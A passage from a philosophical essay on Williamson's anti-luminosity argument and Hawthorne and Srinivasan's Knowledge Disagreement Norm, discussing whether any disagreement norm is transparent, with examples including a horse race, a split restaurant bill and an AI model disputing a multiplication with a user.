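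Weatherson describes how a feeling and a belief about it might be tightly connected. In a character he calls Mr Davis, the feeling of cold and the belief that he feels cold are the same brain state, so the belief ends when the feeling does.

Whether this belief is safe depends on what must be true in similar cases. Suppose Mr Davis guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. He is right but doesn't know it. If safety required only that what he believes be true in similar cases, his guess would be safe, because 193 plus 245 is 438 in every possible case. Weatherson therefore applies safety to the belief itself, understood as a particular brain state. That state could easily have been the belief that the sum is 338, so the guess was unsafe. But the brain state that is Mr Davis's feeling of cold could not have been a false belief that he feels cold. He can therefore know this right up to the last moment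 at which he feels cold.

Weatherson claims only that people might be like this. He also allows that Mr Davis has ordinary judgments about how he feels, stored in another part of the brain. He grants that Williamson's argument may well show that those judgments fall short of knowledge near the boundary.

### Safety for degrees of confidence

Williamson anticipated the constitutive tie and offered a second version of safety to address it. On this version, a person knows something only if it is true in every very similar case where they are as confident of it, or only slightly less confident. This applies even when the lower confidence is not enough for belief.

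Confidence here is the degree to which someone relies on a claim in practical reasoning, which can differ greatly from how probable they think it is. *Losing confidence in luminosity* (Goldstein and Waxman 2020) adapts an example from Williamson in which Billy is about to draw a ball from a bag of 99 red balls and one black one. He thinks it 99 per cent probable that the ball will be red. But he pays $1 for a ticket that will win him $1,000 if it is black, so he is relying on the odds and hardly at all on the ball being red.

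Suppose that believing something takes a confidence of at least 0.8, and that the woman's confidence is exactly 0.8 in the last millisecond that she feels cold. In the next millisecond it is 0.7999. She no longer feels cold and no longer believes she does, as the constitutive tie requires. But she still relies almost as heavily on the claim that she feels cold, which is now false. So by the confidence version of safety, she didn't know a millisecond earlier that she felt cold.

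Berker argues that this version is too strict. He measures feelings of cold in imaginary units called freezons. A person's feeling falls from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and their confidence that they feel cold falls in proportion, from 1 to 0. They believe they feel cold while their confidence is above 0.8, and they do feel cold while the level is above 30 freezons, so they stop believing it exactly when it stops being true. The confidence version implies that just above 30 freezons this person is too unreliable to know that they feel cold. Berker finds this absurd, since it is hard to see how they could be more reliable.

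Srinivasan finds it easy to see how. She imagines Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion of it that is full. When the glass is obviously only a fifth full, he is 20 per cent confident that it is at least half full, although anyone who looks can judge more accurately.

Berker considers the reply that the ideal might be complete certainty while one feels cold, followed by a sudden drop to zero. He argues that some gradual changes in confidence must be good enough for knowledge, or we are on the way to scepticism. Similarly, people rightly rely on a warning light built to turn red above a certain temperature, even though it takes a moment to change colour.

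To test this, Srinivasan describes a much better judge of glasses, Henrietta, who watches a full glass drain. Her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until it almost is, then climbs steeply. It reaches 80 per cent, her threshold for belief, exactly when the glass is half empty, so all her beliefs are safely true. Yet just before that point she was 79 per cent confident that the glass was at least half empty, which was false. If several independent decisions had depended on it, she would probably have acted on the falsehood in some of them. Srinivasan takes this as a reason to deny that Henrietta knows, at the exact halfway point, that the glass is at least half empty. Srinivasan also denies that this leads to scepticism, since even Henry knows much of the time whether a glass is half full.

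Another of her examples has Mirra looking at a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. Mirra is 70 per cent confident that the first row consists of barns, just enough for her to believe it, and 69 per cent confident about the second. It does seem odd to say that she knows the first are barns. This example supports the confidence version of safety better than Henrietta's does, because Mirra can barely tell barns from fakes, while Henrietta's confidence at least responds sharply to the water level.

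Berker's final answer is that the argument begs the question. Even if his opponents found a more plausible condition on confidence, they would still have to show that people's confidence always changes too gradually to satisfy it. But there may be a constitutive tie, tight enough for knowledge, between how cold someone feels and how confident they are that they feel cold. His opponents will not persuade a luminist by assuming that there is no such tie.

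Srinivasan responds that philosophers generally proposed these ties to save luminosity, so the ties give it no independent support. She is right about that, but the ties could still exist. Berker has shown that Williamson's argument needs a premise about how people's feelings and confidence are related, and neither Berker nor Williamson has established what that relation is.

Goldstein and Waxman offer a way round the impasse. They define a person's confidence in a claim as the chance that the person relies on it across nearby possible cases. Confidence is ideally reliable when it matches the objective chance that the claim is true. Their theory implies that the confidence version of safety is often wrong, as Berker said, but that luminosity fails too. At the last millisecond when the woman feels cold, she doesn't feel cold in roughly half of the cases she can't tell apart from her own. Ideally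 reliable confidence that she feels cold would then be about one half, which is too low for knowledge. Besides this account of confidence, the argument assumes only that knowledge requires high confidence, so luminists can't answer it by rejecting safety, as Neta and Rohrbaugh do. They would have to reject the account of confidence, for instance by denying that the woman's confidence ought to reflect cases in which she feels something different.

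### Barz's defence

Barz accepts the confidence version of safety but argues that feeling cold is still luminous. He relies on what the philosopher David Chalmers calls direct phenomenal concepts, which contain the experiences they are about. Barz compares them to quotation marks. A quotation of the word "tree" contains that word, and in the same way the woman can form a concept that contains her present feeling and use it to think that she is having a feeling of that kind.

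A millisecond later the feeling has changed. She can no longer form the same concept, because the feeling it contained is gone. So she can't have the earlier thought, and she can't believe it falsely or be 0.7999 confident of it.

Barz considers the objection that such thoughts are safe only because they have so little content. Wittgenstein imagined someone who puts a hand on top of their head and says "I am this tall." They can't be wrong, but they haven't found out how tall they are. Barz admits he has sometimes found this objection compelling. He answers that nobody can have a feeling without some idea of what it is like, so the thought is not empty. He concedes that it is hard to say what anyone could infer from it.

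Barz also concedes that someone who uses the ordinary concept of feeling cold can falsely believe that they feel cold. But the woman on the cold morning was trying to decide whether her feeling counted as cold. On Barz's defence, she knows that she feels like this, which doesn't answer her question. Someone who wants to know whether their grounds for a belief are strong has a similar problem, because they too need to classify their grounds.

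Williamson's argument against luminosity is about states, such as feeling cold. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, defends luminosity and thinks that mental events and processes are among the best candidates for it. Even if no interesting state is luminous, other things in the mind might be.

### From knowledge to justification

Luminists can also give up the claim about knowledge and defend a similar one about justification. Berker calls a condition lustrous if, whenever one is in it, one is in a position to believe with justification that one is. He argues that Williamson has not shown that feeling cold isn't lustrous, even if Williamson has shown that it isn't luminous.

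Justified beliefs can be false. Berker may be justified in believing that his copy of *Knowledge and Its Limits* is on his desk at home, even if a burglar has just taken it. A safe belief must be true, since every case is similar to itself. So justification doesn't require safety, and we can't derive a margin for error from such a requirement. A millisecond after the woman stops feeling cold, she may still be justified in believing that she feels cold.

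Declan Smithies makes the stronger claim that a person has justification to believe something if and only if they have justification to believe that they have it. This rules out both having justification without any reason to think so and being justified in thinking one has justification when one has none. Smithies distinguishes what people have justification to believe from what they are able to believe in a well-founded way. Williamson's argument relies on people's limited ability to form accurate beliefs, so it may not apply to what they have justification to believe.

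Berker's idea could be applied to Lackey's norm, which allows the diner to keep his belief about the bill if his confidence was highly justified. For the idea to help, having highly justified confidence would have to be a lustrous condition, and Berker argues only that Williamson's reasoning does not refute claims of this kind. Even if the condition is lustrous, the diner could be justified in believing that he meets it when he doesn't. He would then keep his belief and break the norm while justifiably thinking that he was following it.

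Smithies's view could exclude this error if it also covers degrees of justification. Near the line between high and moderate justification, the diner would always have justification for the correct view of which side he was on. But he might be unable to use it, because a change too small for him to notice could change what he has justification to believe about his position while he went on thinking as before. So the retreat gives a follower of Lackey's norm justification for the right answer without ensuring that they can reach it. Smithies also has to reject Williamson's result that a belief can be rational even though one's evidence makes it almost certain that the belief is not rational.

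Sven Rosenkranz (2021), in *Justification as Ignorance*, tries to restore full luminosity. He holds that you have justification for a claim when you are in no position to know that you are in no position to know it. Smith gives an example. You left your car in a car park 15 minutes ago, and nothing suggests that it has moved, so you have justification for believing that it is still there. Then you see a car coming towards you and gradually recognise the colour, the make, the bumper stickers and the number plate. After two minutes it is obvious that this is either your car or a nearly perfect copy. You are now in a position to know that you can't know where your car is, so you no longer have justification for believing that it is still in the car park.

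Rosenkranz argues that if you have done everything you can to settle the matter, you can't mistakenly believe that you still have justification. Once the justification has gone, you know that you are in no position to know that the car is where you left it. You can't know this while also believing that you are in no position to know it. So the belief that you have justification doesn't outlast the justification in any similar case. This is another constitutive tie, but it depends on assumptions about knowledge rather than on a theory of feelings.

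Smith agrees that this blocks the usual argument, but he notes that the same reasoning would protect the condition of simply being in no position to know something, which Rosenkranz admits is not luminous. He then changes the premise about dispositions. If people could easily have gone on believing something a moment longer, they could also easily have stopped believing it a moment earlier. At the first moment when you lack justification, you either still believe that you have it or you don't. If you do, your belief a moment before was unsafe. If you don't, you could easily have stopped believing it a moment earlier, when you did have justification. In that possible case you have justification without knowing it, so justification isn't luminous.

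On Rosenkranz's account, people who have investigated as well as they can may overlook justification that they have, but they can't wrongly believe that they have it. If a norm lets people keep justified beliefs, those who follow it this carefully would sometimes revise a belief unnecessarily but would never keep one they should revise. This would not be enough for Lackey's norm as it stands, because that norm depends on how strong the justification is, and Rosenkranz's condition is all or nothing.

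### What each side must give up

A luminist who accepts safety for outright belief has to reject the confidence version to keep luminosity for feelings, at least for beliefs about one's own feelings. Some reject it because they hold that self-knowledge is "no cognitive achievement". On this view, it is part of the meaning of words like "cold" and "pain" that people know when they feel these things, and they do not detect their feelings by a process that could be reliable or unreliable. Srinivasan replies that Williamson then has no argument to offer them, but that they have already conceded his main point, because they save luminosity by making self-knowledge a different kind of thing from other knowledge.

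Williamson and his defenders have to reject the constitutive tie or hold that it is not enough for knowledge. Berker points out that those who reject it have to argue against it separately for feelings, meanings, rationality and so on. Those who accept it and rely on the confidence version of safety must say that Henrietta doesn't know the glass is half empty at the exact halfway point, although she never gets it wrong.

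Showing that feelings are luminous would do little to support transparent disagreement norms. Weatherson thinks that very few states could work as Mr Davis's feeling of cold does. Knowing where to buy the best Guinness is not one of them, and he accepts Williamson's case against the KK principle. A transparent norm also requires people to be able to tell when its condition does not obtain. According to *Anti-luminosity*, Williamson's argument against luminosity fails, but a simple argument still refutes the claim that people always know whether or not they feel cold.

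The tie would have to extend to justification, or to what people ought to believe. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, considers this the best hope for philosophers who want norms that nobody can break through blameless ignorance. They would have to hold that what a person ought to do depends on what they believe they ought to do. For Lackey's norm, this would mean that if the diner concluded after full reflection that his confidence in $43 was highly justified, he would be right. Lackey could then no longer say that a sincere and reflective dogmatist had overestimated the strength of their grounds.

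## Hawthorne and Srinivasan's case that no disagreement norm is transparent

John Hawthorne and Amia Srinivasan accept Williamson's conclusion about luminosity and apply it to disagreement. Their chapter, *Disagreement Without Transparency: Some Bleak Thoughts*, appeared in 2013 in a collection edited by Christensen and Lackey. According to *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, a review of the collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think epistemologists want a principled, general and intuitively satisfying account of what one ought to believe when someone disagrees. They propose a very general norm and argue that people will find it unsatisfying for a reason that counts equally against its rivals.

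### The Knowledge Disagreement Norm

Two people have watched a close horse race. Anna believes that the grey horse won, and Carl believes that it didn't. In the formulation that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the Knowledge Disagreement Norm (KDN) has three clauses, which for Anna come to this:

- She ought to trust Carl, and believe that the grey horse didn't win, if and only if trusting him would result in her knowing that it didn't.
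- She ought to dismiss Carl, and go on believing that the grey horse won, if and only if sticking to her view would result in her knowing that it did.
- In all other cases, she ought to suspend judgment.

The clauses come from a ranking of outcomes. In a passage quoted by Broncano-Berrocal and Simion, Hawthorne and Srinivasan say that if knowledge is the main goal of our thinking, it is natural to rank knowing above withholding belief, and withholding belief above believing without knowledge. If Carl stood at the finishing line while Anna was at the back of the crowd, she can get the best outcome by trusting him. If only Anna had a clear view, she can get the best outcome by ignoring him. If neither saw well enough to know, either belief would leave her with the worst outcome, even if it happened to be true, so she does best to suspend judgment. The first two clauses can't conflict, because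 people can know only what is true, and it can't be true both that the grey horse won and that it didn't.

What Anna ought to do depends on whether she would gain knowledge by trusting Carl, and she might not gain it even if he knows. Suppose Carl does know, but he is standing among friends who are lying about the race as a joke, and Anna happened to ask him rather than one of them. By Williamson's safety requirement, she would not gain knowledge by trusting him, because she could easily have trusted a liar. If her own view of the finish was poor, she ought to suspend judgment, even though Carl knows the answer.

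None of the KDN's clauses mentions peers, so the norm covers unequal disagreements as it stands. If a customer thinks two medicines are safe to take together and a pharmacist says they aren't, the customer would normally gain knowledge by trusting the pharmacist, and so ought to do so. The pharmacist, who already knows, ought to dismiss the customer's view. Most real disagreements are unequal in some such way, and a norm for peers has to be extended before it applies to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a merit of the KDN that if everyone follows it, knowledge will tend to spread from those who have it to those who don't.

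Under the norm, people whom the Equal Weight View treats alike can also be required to respond differently. If each diner's share is $43 and the first diner knows this, he ought to keep his belief and his friend ought to adopt it, however good her record with past bills. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in the *Introduction* to the collection, report that Hawthorne and Srinivasan raise difficulties for the view that someone who knows something should stop believing it when others disagree, even when the others appear to be better judges. If learning of a disagreement can destroy knowledge, which philosophers dispute, both diners may fall under the third clause. The norm concerns outright belief and does not specify how people should adjust their degrees of confidence once neither of them knows.

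In the 17 × 24 exchange, the model has answered 408 and the user insists on 418. Since 408 is right, nobody could come to know that it is wrong, so the first clause can't apply to the model. The model ought to keep its answer if doing so would leave it with knowledge, and otherwise suspend judgment, which in practice might mean redoing the calculation. Whether or not a model can know things in the full sense, its answer can be safe or unsafe. The product of 17 and 24 could not have been different, so safety here has to depend on the process that produced the answer, as it did for Mr Davis's guess at 193 plus 245. The model ought to keep its answer if it used a method of multiplication that rarely goes wrong. But if it produced a number that resembled the answers to similar questions, and could as easily have produced 418, it ought to suspend judgment even though it is right.

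The user's obligation depends on the same facts. If the model multiplies reliably, the user would come to know that the product is 408 by trusting it. If the model guessed, the user would get a true belief without knowledge by trusting it, and so ought to suspend judgment too. If the model had printed 418 while the user had carefully worked out 408 on paper, the model ought to defer to the user. The conversation could look much the same in all these cases, with one number from the model and another from the user.

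### Who knows?

The obvious complaint about the KDN is that at least one party to a disagreement doesn't know, and often neither can tell which. Anna and Carl may each be equally sure of having had the better view of the finish.

To apply the norm deliberately, Anna would have to reason that trusting Carl would give her knowledge, that the norm requires her to trust him if so, and that she therefore ought to trust him. But trusting him would give her knowledge only if he is right, so if she knows that it would, she can work out that the grey horse didn't win, which settles the dispute. The same goes for the second clause, since she can't know that her belief would be knowledge without being able to work out that it is true. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion remark that if I knew that you were the one who knew, of course I should stop disagreeing with you, but in most disagreements I don't know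 that.

Anna can conform to the norm without reasoning in this way. If she saw the finish clearly and goes on believing what she saw, she has done what the KDN requires, though she may be unable to know that she has. So the complaint assumes that a norm must be transparent.

Hawthorne and Srinivasan concede that the KDN isn't transparent. They reply, according to Broncano-Berrocal and Simion, that norms that are much more internalist have the same defect, because people have imperfect access to their own minds as well as to the outside world.

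### The retreat to internal triggers

Srinivasan describes the usual response to such complaints in her 2015 paper, which draws on the chapter. Some philosophers hold that people ought to do whatever would maximise the good. Critics object that people can't always know which action that is. So other philosophers propose that people ought to do what they believe would maximise the good, or what would probably maximise it. The new triggering condition concerns a person's own beliefs or evidence, which seem easier to know about than an action's consequences.

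Someone who likes the KDN but wants to be able to tell what it requires could make the same moves. The simplest lets Anna keep her belief if and only if she believes that she knows who won. This norm is very lenient, since stubborn people nearly always believe that they know. It also isn't transparent. Anna's conviction that she knows may weaken slowly as Carl talks, like that of the man waiting for his friend at the party, and at some point she will believe that she knows without being able to tell that she still believes it.

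A stricter version lets her keep her belief if and only if she is justified in believing that she knows. On a reliabilist view, she may be no better able to tell whether she meets this condition than whether she knows who won. On an access internalist view, her justification consists of reasons she can reflect on, but those can also weaken by tiny steps. She remembers the finish vividly as she leaves the racecourse and hardly at all a month later. At some point in between, she has only just enough justification, and by Williamson's argument she can't know that she has enough. Requiring her to be justified in believing that she is justified doesn't help, because she can gradually lose that justification too.

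Stating the norm in terms of probability also runs into a problem, even though probability seems suited to people who are unsure of the facts. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that the first diner may discount his friend's sum if and only if she has drunk more than 300 ml of wine. He can judge how much she has drunk to within 50 ml either way, and before looking he has no reason to expect one amount over another. So he can know that she has drunk more than 300 ml only if she has drunk more than 350 ml. To avoid this difficulty, we could change the rule so that he may discount her sum if and only if it is at least 90 per cent probable, on his evidence, that she has drunk more than 300 ml.

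As in Williamson's example of the clock, his evidence is what he knows by looking. If she has had 340 ml, his evidence leaves open everything from 290 to 390 ml, and nine-tenths of that range is above 300, so the new condition is just met. But for all he knows, she has had only 320 ml, in which case his evidence would leave open everything from 270 to 370 ml, and the probability that she has had more than 300 would be 70 per cent. He can be sure that the probability is at least 90 per cent only if he can rule out every amount below 340 ml, and for that she must have had at least 390 ml. The change of rule has therefore only moved the 50 ml stretch in which the condition is met and he can't know that it is.

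In one respect he is now worse off. If his friend has had 360 ml, he can rule out anything below 310 ml, so he knows that she has had more than 300 ml and would have known what the original rule allowed. But he can't rule out 320 ml, so he doesn't know that the probability that she has had more than 300 ml is at least 90 per cent, even though on his evidence it is 100 per cent.

The example relies on Williamson's view that evidence is what one knows, and on a fixed margin of error. In *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized*, Williamson (2008) argues for a similar but more general result. He defines operational epistemology as, roughly, the search for transparent rules for thinking. He extends his earlier argument to probabilistic settings, using a formal framework with probabilities of probabilities and expectations of expectations, and concludes that operational epistemology can't work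 there either. The extension responds to a critic who might suspect that the earlier argument had only exposed an oddity in the everyday concept of knowledge, which we could avoid by talking about probabilities instead.

The remaining option is a norm based on how things seem, on which Anna keeps her belief if and only if it still seems to her, after careful thought, that the grey horse won. Srinivasan includes a thing's seeming to be so among the conditions that aren't transparent, and the argument from gradual change applies to it as it does to feeling cold. But she thinks the most powerful reason to give up on transparency comes from introspection. She sometimes can't tell, even after careful consideration, whether she is angry or merely annoyed, or whether she believes something or is agnostic about it. She grants that she always knows she is feeling "just this", but she can't always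 tell which concept the feeling falls under. In Barz's account, the woman on the cold morning is left with the same difficulty.

Srinivasan finds it harder still to tell exactly how confident she is of something or how probable it is on her evidence. This is a problem for the Equal Weight View even when each party knows that the other is a peer. If a peer has credence 0.3, someone with credence 0.7 should move to 0.5, but someone with credence 0.66 should move to 0.48. Few people could tell by introspection which of these credences they had. The difference is too small to matter much, but a transparent norm would have to leave no room for even this much uncertainty about what it requires.

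### From conditions to norms

The general argument covers all the candidate triggers at once. Srinivasan reads "one ought to do X if and only if C" as requiring X when C obtains and forbidding X when it doesn't, so doing X conforms to the norm exactly when C obtains. Suppose a norm of this form were transparent. A competent person who knows what the norm requires could then always know whether doing X would conform to it, and could infer from this whether C obtains. C would therefore be transparent. So if there are no transparent conditions, there are no transparent norms.

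The KDN combines three norms of this form, one for each response. A person who can't tell whether the condition that triggers one of these norms is met can't always know whether the corresponding response conforms to it.

The argument assumes only that people can draw a simple inference and know its conclusion. It covers bad norms too, because knowing a norm, in Srinivasan's sense, only means knowing what it requires. She restricts the result to basic actions. An action is basic if a competent person knows how to perform it and can tell, in the situation, whether they are performing it. Without this restriction, a norm could fail to be transparent just because someone didn't know how to do what it required. "Believe the truth about who won" would be such a norm for Anna, but "suspend judgment" normally wouldn't.

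Norms of permission aren't transparent either. Srinivasan imagines that Arthur may eat a cake if and only if someone baked it for him. He can be certain of not breaking this norm if he leaves the cake alone, but he doesn't know whether he may eat it. If the norm were transparent, he would know whether each available action conforms to it. Similarly, someone who may keep a disputed belief only under certain conditions could be sure of complying by giving it up, but might not know whether they may keep it. Srinivasan adds that in matters of belief, doing nothing is hardly an option, since people always already believe something.

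### Always suspending judgment

The play-safe norm of suspending judgment in every disagreement may be a counterexample to the claim that no disagreement norm is transparent. It fits Srinivasan's form if the triggering condition is one that always obtains, such as everything's being identical to itself. Anyone who knows this norm seems able to tell, in any dispute, that suspending judgment conforms to it and that keeping or switching beliefs doesn't.

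Srinivasan argues that even a condition that always obtains may not be transparent. It can be described in a way that hides the fact that it always obtains, as "water is H₂O" does for someone who knows no chemistry. She also says that a person with strong evidence of having taken a drug that prevents people from doing simple sums may be unable to know that 2 + 2 is not 5. But these examples don't settle the matter. We can state the norm as a plain instruction to suspend judgment, which leaves the follower no condition to recognize, and someone whose reasoning a drug may have impaired is arguably not the competent follower that her definition requires.

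People can more plausibly be ignorant of whether they disagree at all, since the other person may be joking or may mean something different by the same words. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Ernest Sosa, another contributor to the collection, who thinks it an open question how much apparent disagreement among philosophers is real and how much comes from an illusion that they are discussing the same question. People may also be unable to tell whether they have suspended judgment. Someone may try to give up a belief but keep just enough conviction to count as still having it.

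If we set these doubts aside, as Srinivasan does with the second when she considers only basic actions, the norm looks transparent, and her claim that there are no transparent norms seems slightly too strong. Williamson leaves room for this exception in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized*, where he says that people can always know whether they are complying with a rule only if the rule is trivial. In her thesis, Srinivasan also restricts the argument against luminosity to non-trivial conditions, which she defines as those that come in degrees and sometimes but not always obtain.

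The exception is of little use to anyone who wants a disagreement norm. A person who always suspends judgment gives up their belief that 2 + 2 = 4 when someone like Harry denies it, and learns nothing from the pharmacist. A person who always stands firm, as Harry does, follows an equally transparent norm. Such norms are easy to follow because they ignore all the differences between disagreements that philosophers want a disagreement norm to take into account. If Williamson is right that only trivial conditions are transparent, then Hawthorne and Srinivasan's conclusion holds for the norms worth discussing.

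### Not always knowable and never knowable

A norm whose requirements people can't always know is very different from one that Srinivasan calls opaque, whose followers are never in a position to know which action conforms to it. Her example of an opaque norm requires people who hold tickets in a fair lottery to buy a Ferrari today if and only if their ticket will win tomorrow. They can know that they will probably lose, but not that they will lose.

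The KDN, by contrast, is what Srinivasan calls contextually transparent. A customer in a pharmacy can usually know that they would learn something by trusting the pharmacist, and Lackey can know that she would keep her knowledge by dismissing Harry. Even in the wine example, with the original rule, the diner can tell whether he may discount his friend's answer if she has had one small glass or most of a bottle, and he is at a loss only if she has drunk between 250 and 350 ml. Still, one such failure is enough to stop the KDN from being transparent without qualification.

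This argument, like the one against luminosity, does not show how common the failures are. Faria (2022), in *Gnostic Disagreement Norms*, accepts that nobody can always know whether they are complying with a norm of this kind, but maintains that some norms are more informative than others.

The argument also does not show that internal triggers are knowable more often than external ones. Srinivasan regards this as largely an empirical question. People may be able to tell whether a pharmacist knows about medicines more often than they can tell whether their own credence is above 0.7. If so, someone who wants a norm whose demands are usually knowable might do better with the KDN than with a norm about their own state of mind.

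### How much the conclusion owes to anti-luminosity

Luminists can accept nearly everything Hawthorne and Srinivasan say about existing disagreement norms. Even if Berker is right that people can always tell whether they feel cold, and even if they can also always tell how things seem to them, they still can't always tell whether someone is their peer or whether their own reasoning is reliable. A juror who remembers every word of the testimony may still misjudge which verdict it supports.

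The KDN is even further from being transparent, because its first two triggers include the truth or falsehood of the disputed claim. Anna can't satisfy the second clause unless the grey horse won, and her feelings don't guarantee that it did. All these conditions are more like the parked car than the cold morning. Ordinary problems such as missing information and misleading evidence hide them from people, so we don't need an argument about milliseconds to show that they aren't transparent.

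Williamson's argument matters when someone tries to replace these triggers with a purely inner state, such as feeling sure. If the argument fails for feelings, and feeling sure is transparent as well as luminous, then a norm of keeping a disputed belief if and only if one feels sure of it could be transparent. Harry would then conform by continuing to deny that 2 + 2 = 4, if he felt sure, and so would Keith by continuing to believe that Tom was the library thief, if he still felt sure after hearing about the twin.

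The natural fix is to require that the believer be sure for good reasons, or as a result of thinking carefully. But whether reasons are good depends on what the evidence supports, and whether someone has thought carefully depends at least partly on how reliably they reasoned. So the revised norm relies on the same kind of condition it was meant to avoid. A luminist about feelings can have a transparent norm that doesn't fault dogmatists, or a more plausible one that isn't transparent. For a norm that is both transparent and plausible, they would have to show that people can always tell how well their reasons support their beliefs, which is a far more ambitious claim than that people can always tell whether they feel cold.

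### What is bleak about it

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hawthorne and Srinivasan hold that a satisfying disagreement norm would need an "ought" that depends on transparent conditions. If there are no such conditions, the search for a satisfying norm was bound to fail. They describe this as "a general problem for the ambition to formulate all sorts of epistemic norms". The problem therefore counts against their own norm, the KDN, as much as against the Equal Weight View. The KDN may be correct, but someone who consults it during an argument may have to settle the argument before they can tell what the norm requires.

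The reviewer finds this discouraging on behalf of a friend, a philosopher he calls Sophia. She had thought contemporary epistemology boring until an essay on disagreement made her hope that epistemologists could give useful advice about what to believe. If Hawthorne and Srinivasan are right, he worries, people like Sophia are victims of a bait-and-switch, drawn in by the promise of advice and then given more theory.

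Kelly's chapter in the same collection gives Sophia little more hope. By then he had adopted the Total Evidence View, on which the right response depends on all of a person's evidence, including the fact that a peer disagrees. Kelly argues that one usually can't say how someone should respond to a disagreement without first judging how well the evidence supported their original view. He compares dogmatism with hypocrisy. We can show that someone is a hypocrite by comparing what they do with what they preach, without deciding which moral standards are correct, but to show that someone is dogmatic we have to decide what it was reasonable for them to believe. In hard cases, he thinks, people have only their own judgment to go on. This would be true even if every feeling were luminous, because the problem is the difficulty of weighing evidence, not a limit to self-knowledge.

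In her later paper, Srinivasan extends the bleak conclusion from belief to conduct and recommends what she calls a more tragic outlook. Her example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Following the classicist E. R. Dodds, she attributes his downfall to ignorance and bad luck rather than to a flaw such as pride. On this outlook, someone can want to respond correctly to a disagreement, think about it as carefully as anyone could, and still violate the norm.

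## Whether a norm must guide the agent and settle blame

Hawthorne and Srinivasan's conclusion is bleak only if a norm is defective when its followers can't always tell what it requires. Many philosophers have thought such norms defective, and Srinivasan quotes several at length because colleagues had told her that nobody holds this view.

James Pryor, explaining the view without endorsing it, writes that a usable recipe for forming beliefs must refer to "circumstances such that the subject can tell whether they obtain". Others make the same point in ethics, usually against the rule that people ought to do whatever would have the best results. According to Frank Jackson, a guide to action "must in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind", and an action's actual results are not. James Hudson prefers subjective theories, on which right action depends on the agent's own beliefs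 or evidence, because their conditions "guarantee the agent's ability to use them to guide her actions". Allan Gibbard complains that an objective theory "offers no guidance when we know we are ignorant of relevant facts".

Other philosophers are more concerned with blame. W. D. Ross held that the idea of obligation includes the idea "that the non-discharge of an obligation is blameworthy". He concluded that our obligations must depend on circumstances we can know about, since otherwise we could fail to meet them through no fault of our own. Matthias Steup argues similarly that a justified belief is a permissible one, "for which the subject cannot justly be blamed".

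A norm can guide an agent without settling whether the agent is to blame for violating it. A speed limit guides drivers well enough on most days, but a driver who hasn't noticed that their speedometer is broken may exceed the limit without being to blame.

### One more place than there are guests

Suppose the host of a Seder, the Passover meal, follows the rule of laying one more place than there will be guests. The rule isn't transparent, because the host can't always know in advance whether someone will fail to turn up or bring a cousin. It still seems useful, since the host usually knows how many people are coming, adds one, and gets it right.

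Srinivasan uses this example to argue that a norm can guide people, in the ordinary sense of the word, without being transparent. It seems enough that they can sometimes know what it requires. But many external norms meet this condition. People usually know that their eyesight is reliable, so they can usually follow a reliabilist norm for what they see. The customer in the pharmacy can follow the KDN. Anyone who relaxes the demand for guidance this far can no longer use it to reject such norms.

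An internalist may answer that guidance matters most when people are unsure what to think, and that external norms fail in those situations. The KDN helps the customer, who hardly needed help, but it seems to do little for Anna and Carl, who each think they had the better view of the race.

Srinivasan questions whether guidance requires even this much knowledge. Nobody can know what her rule about lottery tickets and Ferraris requires, but if only one of a million tickets wins, each ticket holder knows they will almost certainly comply by not buying a Ferrari. She suggests that a norm guides people in a situation if it is suitably related to another norm whose requirements they can know in that situation, such as "don't buy a Ferrari if your ticket will probably lose". Similarly, if Anna knows that Carl stood nearer the finishing line, she may know that she would probably gain knowledge by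 trusting him. Srinivasan leaves open how closely the two norms must be related, and if a loose relation is enough, nearly every norm guides people.

Hughes argues in *Epistemology Without Guidance* that epistemologists face this difficulty however they define guidance. On a strict definition, a norm guides people only when they do what it requires because it requires it. Someone who orders salmon instead of pork complies with the law of Leviticus, but the law has guided them only if it was part of their reason for choosing salmon. Hughes also accepts John Hyman's view that a fact can be someone's reason only if they know it. So a norm could always guide people only if they always knew what it required, and no norm worth discussing meets that standard.

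On a laxer definition, a norm guides people if their belief results from a disposition to comply with it. Hughes imagines thieves who steal what they take to be a Brueghel from an Italian church, unaware that the police have swapped it for a replica. Their belief that they have a Brueghel is false, but it results from their disposition to believe only truths about such things. On the lax definition, the norm of believing only what is true has guided them even though they broke it. This definition rules out no sensible norm, so it can't help anyone choose between norms.

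### Standards and procedures

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that nobody can apply the norm of believing only what is true. To find out whether it forbids a belief, one must first decide whether the belief is false, which is the question one wanted help with. Anna has the same trouble with the KDN. Hughes replies, as others do, that the norm can guide people indirectly if they follow another norm designed to serve it, such as believing only what the evidence indicates is true.

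Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, similarly distinguish a standard of rightness, which specifies what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose what to do. An action might be right because it has the best results, even though people get better results by keeping promises and telling the truth than by trying to calculate which action is best. Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare suggested following commonsense morality, while others prefer to calculate with probabilities. In epistemology, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman say that their theory, on which justified beliefs fit the evidence, is a standard for beliefs and not an assessment of believers.

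A defender of the KDN could treat it as a standard and recommend a procedure to go with it. The two diners might each enter the bill into a calculator, add the tip, divide by five, and accept the result if their results match. This is good advice because they can usually tell whether they have carried out these steps, even when they can't tell which of them knows the answer.

But they can't always tell whether they have entered the right total. If both misread a smudged 3 on the bill as an 8, they will enter the wrong total and think it is right. A purely mental procedure, such as going over the sum until one feels certain, fails for the same reason as the internal versions of the KDN, since certainty also grows by tiny steps.

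Srinivasan concludes that transparency can't distinguish procedures from standards in a principled way. A difference of degree remains, since people may be able to know what a procedure requires in more situations, or in more important ones. She allows that the distinction would be sharper if the standard were opaque. For example, some philosophers think that nobody can ever know which action would have the best results. If they're right, a standard that requires that action is clearly different from a procedure that people can sometimes apply. The KDN isn't opaque, so it and the calculator procedure differ only in how often people can apply them.

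### Fred's donation

The demand that a norm settle blame is harder to defend than the demand that it guide the agent. Srinivasan first sets aside two familiar excuses, being unable to comply with a norm and being innocently ignorant of the norm itself. She calls what remains the Alignment View, on which a competent person who knows a norm and violates it is to blame.

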